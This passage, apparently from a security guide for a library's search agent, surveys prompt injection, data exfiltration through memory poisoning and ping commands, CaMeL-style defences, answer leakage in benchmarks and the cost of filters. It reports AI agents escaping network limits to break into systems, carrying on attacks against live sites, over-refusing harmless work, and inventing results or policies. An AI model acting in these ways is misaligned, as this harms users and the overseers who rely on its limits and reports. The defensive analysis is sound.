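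Their evidence comes from three of their own earlier studies. In one, a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50% in models trained to resist attacks. In another, such models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Yet the training didn't reliably stop attacks. When a retrieved page presented an account deletion as part of a product test, the original model refused, while the trained model obeyed in 78% of attacks of this kind.

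The third study tested frontier models with no attacker and no defensive training. The models kept to least privilege throughout fewer than 15% of requests. Li and Zhao trace this partly to the design of the tools. A narrow tool is harder to call than a broad one because the model must specify more, such as a folder or an account. This result matters most for a library because it concerns ordinary requests. It also suggests having the software fill in the patron's account number, so that the narrow tool is as easy to call as the broad one.

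### Where the argument is weaker

The step from the third premise to the fourth is doubtful. The agent's input can contain the user's grant even if its output does not, because an operator can list the patron's permissions in the instructions and mark which text came from a web page. In Li and Zhao's example, the original model refused the deletion, so it evidently had enough information to object. Models use such information unreliably, which is a good reason to check actions outside the model but a much weaker reason to remove the model's own defences, as Li and Zhao suggest doing.

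Training can also make an agent safer. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), extra training of Llama 3.1 8B cut successful attacks from 4.2% to 0.9% on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Completed tasks rose from 25% to 32%, though the margins of error overlap. This result is consistent with Li and Zhao's formal claim that training can make an agent less safe, but it counts against their broader statement that such training produces "negative security".

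The first premise is also too simple. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing email that contains nothing harmful in itself, so whether a text is harmful can depend on facts outside it.

The largest gap in least privilege is harm from the answer itself. An agent that wrongly tells a patron that two cleaning products are safe to mix has not exceeded any permission. Li and Zhao leave harmful content to refusal and moderation, and list the boundary between content and action as an open problem. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly moves money or deletes records, but a search agent mostly produces answers, so least privilege does not address much of its risk.

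### Permissions for the library's agent

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. An agent that only answered questions would need search and fetch but not email. The library's agent also places holds and emails reading lists, so the library has to limit what each tool can do. The library could allow holds only on the signed-in patron's card, and email only to the address on that card. A program can enforce both rules by comparing account numbers or addresses, without judging what anyone meant.

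A general-purpose assistant is much harder to limit this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has no fixed meaning that a program can check. The permissions an assistant needs also change as its task develops. A library agent has only a few tasks, so staff can write most of its rules in advance.

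**Domain lists.** An operator who gives the search tool a list of permitted sites should apply the same list to the fetch tool, or the agent can leave those sites by following a link. An allowlist still allows everything on a permitted site, including pages that strangers wrote. *SafeSearch*, the test suite for search agents, describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page, which an allowlist that included GitHub would have let through.

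A read-only tool can still send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a web page planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then repeatedly requested an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversation in the image's address. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before most commands that could contact unknown sites, but not before "ping", which checks whether a server responds. Instructions hidden in a file made the agent put secret keys into the address it pinged. An operator should therefore check what data a tool can send, as well as what it can change.

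**Reading and sending.** Both attacks, like the others the paper examined, combined access to private data with a way to send it out. By the paper's count, all eleven let information flow where it shouldn't, while only a little over half involved excessive permissions. OpenAI's advice to keep web searches and private lookups in separate requests addresses the problem of information flow. A finer-grained method, information-flow control, labels each piece of data with its source and limits where data with that label can go. For example, once the library's agent had read a patron's record, the software could stop it from fetching any new web address.

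A language model mixes everything it reads. If the agent reads the patron's record and three web pages, the software can't determine which of them influenced a given sentence, so it has to put the labels of all four sources on the whole answer. After a few steps, almost everything carries every label and the agent can't send anything anywhere. Someone then has to approve exceptions, such as sending the answer to the patron whose record the agent read.

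The software can ask the patron to confirm before it sends an email or places a hold. This works only if the patron understands the request, and people sometimes approve things they don't understand. A message that shows the email's recipient and full text gives the patron much more to judge than "Allow the agent to continue?" It also helps to ask rarely, which is possible because fixed rules can settle most cases. Claude Code combines fixed permission rules, a model that assesses each action, and an optional sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict what commands can reach. The model can reduce interruptions, but an attacker may be able to fool it too.

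A log of every query, page and tool call lets staff find out what an agent did, but it doesn't prevent anything. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) shows where a log can substitute for a block. To stop coding agents from looking up the solutions to test problems, the researchers removed web fetching and banned two commands that display a project's history. Some agents offered no way to disable the commands, so the researchers searched the logs afterwards and marked successful runs as failures if they had used them. This works for test results because they can be cancelled, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as a library sending an email.

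### What a blocked site still lets through

Benchmark designers publish questions and answers online, so a search agent may find the answers during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls internet access a common cause of this problem. Designers therefore have a practical reason to test domain blocks. The answers are easy to recognise, so testing the blocks gives unusually clear evidence of what they can do.

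*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity, whose search tools can be set to allow or block sites and filter by date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the answers from the dataset site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. The benchmark's owners had already restricted access to the original, but other users had uploaded open copies, and some had removed the marker text that helps developers recognise test data.

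In October 2026, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, tested a broader block. It covered sites known to host benchmarks, addresses containing a benchmark's name, and search queries or results that mentioned one. It also restricted access to local files. The table shows five agents on web research questions:

| Agent | Runs that found leaked material | Accuracy on those runs, before and after the block | Overall accuracy, before and after |
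|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8%, 51.9% | 71.3%, 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0%, 76.2% | 64.2%, 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9%, 75.4% | 70.2%, 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1%, 62.2% | 68.6%, 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6%, 46.5% | 63.4%, 58.3% |

The block clearly removed something useful to the agents, especially Agents-A1. Pang and colleagues write that their safeguards virtually eliminate the leakage, but they detected leaks by checking for visits to known benchmark sites, much as the block does. They would therefore have missed an answer copied to an unfamiliar site.

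Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, suggest that such copies can be common. They checked the retrieved text, whatever its source, for the question and its answer, and found leaks on exam preparation sites, question banks and forums as well as dataset sites. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is newer and has had less time to spread, it retrieved the answers to only three.

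Results from Google's agents show that checking only one site for leaked answers can be misleading. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, the agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, so blocking that site would have made little difference. Wang and colleagues later found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the agent, so we can't compare the rates directly. Gemini also scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers can't have raised its score much. Neither study measured how many answers still leaked from other sites after a block.

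An allowlist protects against unwanted material only if the permitted sites don't contain it. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no answer pages for the same 100 exam questions, but its leak rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles. This is a failure only for the purposes of the test, since a good research tool should find the original article.

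A library that wants to keep one dangerous document from its agent can therefore start by blocking the original site. Han and colleagues also recommend searching retrieved text for exact matches with the test questions. The library could similarly search for distinctive sentences from the document, which would catch verbatim copies on any site but miss paraphrases and translations.

### Pages that mislead the agent

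Site lists and text matching don't help with a false page that nobody has seen before. The *SafeSearch* test suite measures how agents handle such pages, using 60 cases for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. In each of the 300 cases, a user asks an ordinary question, and the software appends one invented page to the first five genuine results. A language model then judges whether the agent's final answer has the harmful effect the page was written to cause.

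The current version covers 17 models. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, failing 90.5% of the time in the simplest design, which always searches before it answers. Its failure rate was 77.8% when it chose its own searches and 57.4% in a deep research system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate of any configuration, 4.6%, when it chose its own searches. The choice of model therefore mattered even more than the design of the agent.

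Misinformation was the most serious risk overall. A false article contains no suspicious command for the agent to notice. Planted instructions succeeded less often, and GPT-5 never followed them when it chose its own searches, though it still failed on other risks.

More searching reduced failures. With a budget of nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini failed about 74% of the time when it could stop early and 37% when the software made it use all nine. However, the invented page appeared only in the first search, so every later search added genuine pages. More searching might help less against a false claim that had spread to several real sites, because later searches could return it again.

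The researchers also tried two defences. A reminder that some websites may be unreliable barely helped. A filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove unreliable pages caught 44.2% of the invented ones and cut failures by roughly half. The invented pages weren't especially well disguised, so the filter would probably catch fewer pages from a careful deceiver. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify an unreliable page when that was its only job, but relied on such pages when answering a question. A separate check can therefore be worth having even if it uses the same model as the agent.

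These failure rates don't predict how often real users get bad answers, because every case includes a bad page and the researchers kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had failed. The researchers give two rough indications of how often the problem arises in practice. GPT-4.1 judged 4.3% of 8,933 Google results to be probable content farms, which are sites full of shallow articles written to attract search traffic. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B changed its answers to 46 of 1,000 yes-or-no health questions when given a search tool, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment.

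Patrons may not notice when it happens. A language model scored the helpfulness of agents that chose their own searches, and the average was 91.4 out of 100 without the bad page and 92.2 with it. A library that relies on satisfaction ratings or complaints could miss the problem.

### Separating instructions from retrieved text

Planted instructions are easier to contain than false claims, because the software can limit what retrieved text can change. The simplest methods still rely on the model. An operator can mark the retrieved text as untrusted (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares such methods on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Under attack, the model completed 60.9% of its tasks with no defence, 66.2% with spotlighting and 69.9% with the request repeated. It completed only 32.0% with a detector for planted instructions, so a badly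 tuned detector can prevent more tasks from being completed than the attacks do. Some failures resulted from the benchmark's design. In one case, the planted text had replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay.

CaMeL enforces the separation in software. Suppose a patron asks the library's agent to find three articles on coastal erosion and email them:

1. A planning model receives the patron's request and descriptions of the tools, but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that searches, selects three articles and emails them to the patron.
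2. The software runs the program. It stores the search results as data, which the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the results and selects the articles.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can apply a rule, such as a ban on sending private data to unknown addresses.

If a page contains an instruction to email the patron's borrowing record to a stranger, the instruction may affect the second model's output, but that model can't send anything. The program has no step that reads the record, and text on the page can't add one.

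Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL with five models. They used a version of AgentDojo in which a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
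| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The planning model has to write its program before it can see any results, so it can't adjust the program when the results are unexpected. This approach suits a request to place a hold or send a list, but it works much less well for open-ended research, where each search usually depends on what the last one found.

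Is that cost worth paying with a recent model? GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark it would lose completed tasks and gain nothing. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large tests in which attackers adapted their methods have succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model tested. CaMeL is most valuable against attackers like these, because its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. (Flash Lite's low rate is less impressive than it looks. It completed only 28% of harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions either.)

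All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent treated a web page as data and passed its text on, and the next agent read that text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, which stopped every attack in the test. The fix lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. A library buying a multi-agent system should ask how the agents pass text to one another.

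The experiment left out the rules in step 4, so it measured only whether an attacker could add or change actions. An attacker might still influence the content of an action the patron requested, such as the text of the email. CaMeL also does not protect against false claims. If a page gives wrong advice about bleach, the second model can include it in the answer as fact.

### Whether limits can hold a capable agent

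The main objection to all these limits is that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got around their network restrictions and broke into another company's systems.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such escapes reveal gaps in particular systems and don't prove that containment can't work. For example, an operator might bar an agent from the internet but let it use a shared service that downloads files on request. If that service will contact any address, the agent can still reach the internet through it. The operator has to check every route out, including indirect ones.

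The paper also argues that explicit limits have three advantages over a model's trained behaviour. People can read the rule behind each decision. They can also check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, rather than only testing them against known attacks. Finally, tightening the rules never permits something they used to forbid, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may make it worse at resisting another.

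All three advantages depend on the enforcement software working correctly, and the objection is that it may not. The paper acknowledges that such software is hard to build and validate, particularly when it relies on large, general-purpose services. Its reply is therefore a better reason to prefer limits that people can inspect and repair than to expect those limits to hold against stronger agents.

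The danger also depends on what the agent can use to escape. The library's agent can search, fetch pages, place holds and email one address. If it can't run code, it has far fewer ways to escape than a coding agent with a command line. But it could gain that ability without the library adding a tool, because in newer versions of Anthropic's search the model writes code to sort its results. The library should find out where that code runs and what it can connect to.

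## What wrongly blocked pages cost an agent's user

If a library's agent wrongly refuses a question about cleaning products, the patron knows at once and can rephrase it, ask a librarian or try another search engine. But if a filter drops a poison centre's advice page from the search results, the patron gets an answer that looks complete. The model also has no sign that a page is missing, unless the software provides one. It may answer from the remaining pages or from memory, or report that no evidence exists.

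An agent can turn a gap in its search results into a false statement. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a user who asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved documents didn't cover fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing that month. Similarly, a patron who asks whether a medicine is risky in pregnancy could be told that it isn't because the pages describing the risks were blocked.

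### When the page with the answer is missing

The closest test of silent omission comes from Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They gave agents an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and ran each question twice. In the second run, the software dropped every passage from the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that contained it. The search tool filled the gaps with the next-best passages, so the agent still received a full list. These are the results for 257 questions that people had typed into Google:

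| Agent | Correct, pages present | Correct, pages missing | Wrong, pages missing | Said it didn't know, pages missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% | 4.3% | 79.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8% | 5.8% | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 0.4% |

(The remaining runs produced no answer.)

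Every agent was much more likely to answer wrongly than to respond "I don't know." About 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages. An agent that cites its sources would probably cite that passage, which would make the mistake look well supported.

The scoring counted only exact matches with accepted answers as correct, so it somewhat overstates the number of wrong answers. The fall in correct answers is a better guide to the effect of the missing pages. It was 12.5 percentage points for Opus and 29 for Haiku, and the difference arose because Opus could answer more of the questions from memory. But Opus almost never gave "I don't know" as an answer, so a user would have had trouble telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

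Searching an index that lacks the needed documents can even be worse than not searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models difficult research questions and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The models answered 26.1% of the questions on average with no tools, but only 6.2% when they could search an index without the supporting documents. The index still held documents chosen to look relevant, so this test was harsher than a filter's ordinary mistakes. A user can still lose an answer that the model would have given correctly from memory.

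Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that models were less likely to decline to answer once they had retrieved documents. The share of questions they declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. When the documents were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

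Newer models still have trouble stopping. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions with a flaw such as a false premise. Nine of the ten correctly declined to answer less often when they could search, and the best did so 42.9% of the time. Some of the others kept searching until their budget ran out, which at least doesn't mislead the user. The flaws were in the questions rather than the index, so these rates don't predict how agents respond to a filter.

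An operator could tell the agent to answer only from the retrieved pages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested this instruction on a model given off-topic passages, and the model replied in all 147 runs that it lacked information. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. The strict instruction prevented wrong answers in that test, but the user also lost many correct ones.

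### How often models refuse legitimate requests

False refusals are easier to measure. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task with a harmless, borderline or dangerous target. Refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

The models that refused most often weren't the best at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, and they attribute these refusals to the service through which customers reach the models rather than to the models. A false refusal can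 therefore come from an environment-side safeguard as well as from the agent policy.

*BioFirewall* (2026) found false refusals in work meant to improve safety, when it asked models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the stand-ins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

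Retrieved pages can also cause false refusals. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two models harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, usually including some harmful ones. One question was about the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain, and its passages included one about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose, and most often on chemistry.

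Both models are small and old, and the harmful passages were planted deliberately, so a current agent would probably refuse far less. But the result still complicates the case against filtering, because an accurate index filter would remove some of the passages that set off these refusals. An operator can estimate a filter's net harm to legitimate users by subtracting the false refusals it prevents from the ones it causes.

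### Forty pages through a 3% filter

Suppose an agent tries to read 40 legitimate pages for one task, and its filter wrongly blocks 3% of such pages. That is about the rate at which Bess, the school filter that EFF tested, wrongly blocked pages returned for schoolwork.

1. The agent loses 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 pages on average.
2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 pages get through is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.
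3. The agent therefore loses at least one page in about 70% of tasks.

With overblocking *o* and *n* pages, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − *o*)ⁿ.

Losing one page often does no harm, because another page has the same information. The way Chandradevan and colleagues chose their questions gives a rough idea of how often. They began with 748 of the Google questions for which a search found a passage with the answer. After they removed the source articles, the answer's words still appeared in at least one of the next 50 passages for 491 of the questions (66%), though some of those matches may have been coincidences.

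This protection disappears when a filter's errors concentrate on one subject, because the substitute pages use the same words and the filter blocks them too. Suppose 5% of patrons ask about sexual health, and the filter blocks 41% of legitimate pages on that subject and 1% of everything else. The overall rate is still 3% (the numbers are invented, and every task involves 40 pages on one subject):

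| Patron's subject | Share of tasks | Overblocking | Pages lost per task | Tasks that lose at least one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | 5% | 41% | 16.4 | Almost all |
| Anything else | 95% | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| All subjects | 100% | 3% | 1.2 | 36% |

The share of tasks that lose a page has fallen from 70% to 36%. An operator who tracked only that figure would think this filter was better than one with evenly spread errors, even though one patron in 20 now loses about 16 of 40 pages. Operators should therefore measure overblocking separately for each sensitive subject. The skew in this example is extreme, but tests on health pages found a skew in the same direction, with filters blocking pages on "condoms" and "safe sex" far more often than health sites in general.

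A filter can also remove a well-known site on an ordinary medical subject. In *Search filters*, Hargittai (2005) noticed that Google's safe mode dropped The Breast Cancer Site, which raised money for free mammograms, from its results for "breast cancer". Yahoo's filter kept it.

Self-harm pages that offer support can be hard to tell from those that do damage, because people in recovery describe the same acts in the same words. Even the human coders in Ofcom's study often disagreed. If an agent reports that it found no support groups, a distressed patron may stop looking, and may be less willing than most patrons to ask a librarian why.

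Security researchers have a similar problem, because they need to know how an attack works to prevent it. An advisory that explains a flaw resembles instructions for exploiting it. If the agent misses the advisory and reports no known flaws, the researcher may leave a system unprotected.

### Judging a target by its address

A safeguard that relies on web addresses can also go wrong in security testing. A tester may build a practice copy of a website on their own computer and give it the public site's address. A request about the copy then appears to be about the public site, although nothing leaves the tester's machine. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that models mostly judge such requests by the address.

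Jones and colleagues tested eight models on 20 simple practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real organisations. Every refusal was a mistake, because the servers were dummies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13%, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general willingness to help with attacks rather than to better awareness of the target.

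They propose that an agent examine the target before it decides. It could check the server's response, its security certificate and the content of its pages, and then weigh what it finds alongside the request. They also sort targets into three groups:

- **Red:** government, healthcare, power and transport systems, which an agent should never help to attack.
- **Green:** obvious practice targets, which it should always allow.
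- **Yellow:** everything else, where the decision depends on context.

An agent that checked the target and acted on what it learned would avoid the false refusals on practice servers. The tests cast doubt on whether current training produces such agents. In a second set of tasks, on real websites, the models were supposed to examine the target and then refuse, but they did so in only 18 of 800 runs. They often recognised that a site was live and carried on anyway.

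The tool layer is therefore a better place for the check. An operator could have testers register their practice machines in advance, and have the software confirm where each connection goes. The agent could then test a registered machine whatever its address, and the software would block connections to anything else. Jones and colleagues emphasise that an agent can't reliably verify a user's claim to have permission, and registration helps with that problem too.

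### Telling the agent that something is missing

An ordinary search tool can only estimate whether its results are good enough, but a filter has a record of what it removed. The simplest remedy for unreported removals is to pass that information to the agent.

Chandradevan and colleagues tested this by returning a short message in place of the passages. One version explained that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. Another added a suggestion to try a different query or answer "unknown". They also tried a general instruction in the system prompt, with the search tool unchanged. The table shows how often each agent said it didn't know, on the same 257 questions with the pages missing:

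| Agent | No message | System prompt only | Explanation from the tool | Explanation and suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 19.5% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 24.9% | 34.2% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The message worked very well for the Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. Sonnet and Opus mostly ignored it and answered from memory. They responded better to the system prompt but still usually answered. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, also ignored the message. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a message, its reasoning described a finding the tool had never returned.

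Safety filters usually remove only some of the results, which creates a further difficulty. If the software replaced all five results with a message whenever the filter blocked one, a 3% error rate would leave 14% of searches without results, even though most of the blocked pages wouldn't have mattered. The operator could instead return the remaining pages with a warning, but a similar design did badly. When Chandradevan and colleagues put a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, the share of "I don't know" answers from Haiku and Qwen3-8B rose by only about three percentage points on average. A specific notice, such as "the filter removed two of seven results on this subject", might work better, but they didn't test one.

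The software could also check whether the remaining pages are enough to answer the question. A strict language-model judge used for this check rejected all the results at least once for 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for roughly 30% of the answerable ones. An operator who used it would have fewer silent omissions but more unnecessary warnings.

The worst design is to blank out text and report success. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance and gave it a tool that returned nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the responses were misleading. The study counted repeating the placeholder as misleading, so some of these responses may have done only that.

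With one added sentence requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, misleading responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87% across all types of failure. The status line was almost always accurate, so software can act on it. A filter that withholds text should therefore report the withholding as a distinct status and require the agent to acknowledge it.

### Telling the patron and lifting the block

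The agent may still not mention the gap, so the library's software should put a notice beside the answer, such as "The library's filter withheld 3 of 40 pages about sexual health. This answer may be incomplete." The software should take the text from the filter's record, because models sometimes invent reasons. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models tools that silently returned empty or broken data. In 56.6% of responses, the models treated this as a real result, such as by reporting that a user had no profile data. When Singh added a general instruction to protect privacy, the share of responses in which the models blamed a non-existent policy rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. Such responses are still rare, but a patron who gets one will appeal against a rule when the actual problem is a broken tool.

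A notice helps most when the patron can do something about the block. Adults could have a button that lifts it for one task, in line with the Supreme Court's reasoning about library filters. Teenagers could send the page to a librarian without explaining why they want it. The library should also set a deadline for the reply, since a reply next week won't help a patron who needs the page tonight.

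The software has to enforce the override. A patron who types "the librarian approved this" shouldn't be able to change what the agent can read. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a related case in which a requester told agents that someone had already checked a missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents responded more to this claim than to the absence of the record. Once someone lifts a block, the agent should repeat the search and write a new answer, because the original may rest on a wrong conclusion that adding a citation won't correct.

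The agent could sometimes start the appeal itself. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), the software withholds facts from ordinary tool responses but restores them if the agent sends a valid query to an audit tool. A library could similarly let its agent request a second check of a blocked page by a slower classifier or a librarian. The agent would have to recognise that it needed the page, and the results above suggest that it often won't.

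The library should log each block with the page, the category, the filter's version and any override. Staff can then review a random sample from each sensitive subject to calculate its overblocking rate, which complaints alone won't reveal. Because these logs would also record what people tried to read about sex, illness and crime, the library should leave out patrons' names and delete the entries after review.

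Harald Korneliussen, commenting on Hargittai's post, suggested combining these remedies in workplace filters. The filter would warn the user, log the visit, offer a box for entering a reason, and then let the user continue. This suits pages that a library considers doubtful, but not material that it must not supply.

### Whether notices help people evade the filter

The main objection to notices is that they show a determined user what to look for. A notice confirms that a page exists. If it also includes the category, the user can keep rewording the query until the notice disappears.

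Silence about blocked pages adds little when the pages are on the open web, because the user can run the same search elsewhere and compare the results, much as Edelman did with Google's filter. It would mostly hide the omission from ordinary patrons, who have no reason to make the comparison.

The objection is much stronger for a restricted collection, such as the pathogen data discussed earlier, where even the existence of a record may be sensitive. There, every search could carry a general notice that access rules may limit the results, whether or not the filter removed anything. Bing does something similar for delisted names. The patron would learn less about the particular answer, but would still know whom to ask. Staff could see the details in the log.

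The agent may also get past a filter unintentionally by rewording its searches. On two-step questions, Qwen3-8B made an average of 1.4 searches when it got no message and 4.1 when it got a message that the tool had found nothing reliable. The average fell to 1.7 when the message also suggested that it could answer "unknown". Each new query is another chance for a harmful page to get through the filter. A notice to the agent should therefore include permission to stop and report what it couldn't find, and the software should limit how often the agent can search again after a block.

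## Choosing, combining and testing the layers

No safeguard described so far is good enough alone, so most operators will want several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Operators can't judge a layer's worth from its error rate alone, because that worth depends on how often the layer catches what the others miss.

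### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of harmful cases, and a case gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful cases get through. If all three miss the same cases, 20% get through, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Wrong blocks combine the other way, since one mistake is enough. If each safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate cases, the three together block 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% if their mistakes are independent and 5% if they make the same ones. For safeguards with underblocking *u*₁ to *uₖ* and overblocking *o*₁ to *oₖ*, independence gives

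combined underblocking = *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *uₖ*,

combined overblocking = 1 − (1 − *o*₁)(1 − *o*₂)…(1 − *oₖ*).

Both formulas change if the operator requires agreement before blocking:

| Rule for the three safeguards | Harmful cases let through, if independent | Legitimate cases blocked, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.01% |

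Operators sometimes adopt the last rule without noticing when, to save money, they run a cheap filter first and send only the flagged cases to a better one. The system then stops a case only if both filters flag it, so the cheap filter has to flag doubtful cases too.

Real safeguards usually fall between independence and complete overlap. For two of them, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula

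combined underblocking = *u*₁*u*₂ + *ρ*√[*u*₁(1 − *u*₁)*u*₂(1 − *u*₂)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With two safeguards that each miss 20%, the result is 4% when *ρ* is 0 and 12% when it is 0.5.

A weaker safeguard can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of cases. If the second also misses 10%, and its failures have a correlation of 0.43 with the first layer's, the two together miss about 4.9%. If the second misses 30% but fails independently, they miss 3%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about research priorities. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

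### How much AI safeguards overlap

The most useful measurement for agents comes from Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Yang collected 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked, and checked them with 174 fixed text patterns and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
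|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges in the table came from one vendor and both missed the same 29 actions. Adding a third judge from that vendor, which missed 17% on its own, lowered the total only to 26. If its errors had been independent of the other two judges' errors, the total would have fallen to about five. Pairing judges from different vendors barely helped. Yang converts each result into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Pairs from the same vendor were worth 1.2 to 1.3 layers, and a DeepSeek judge paired with a judge from another vendor was worth 1.3 to 1.4. The text patterns combined with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1.

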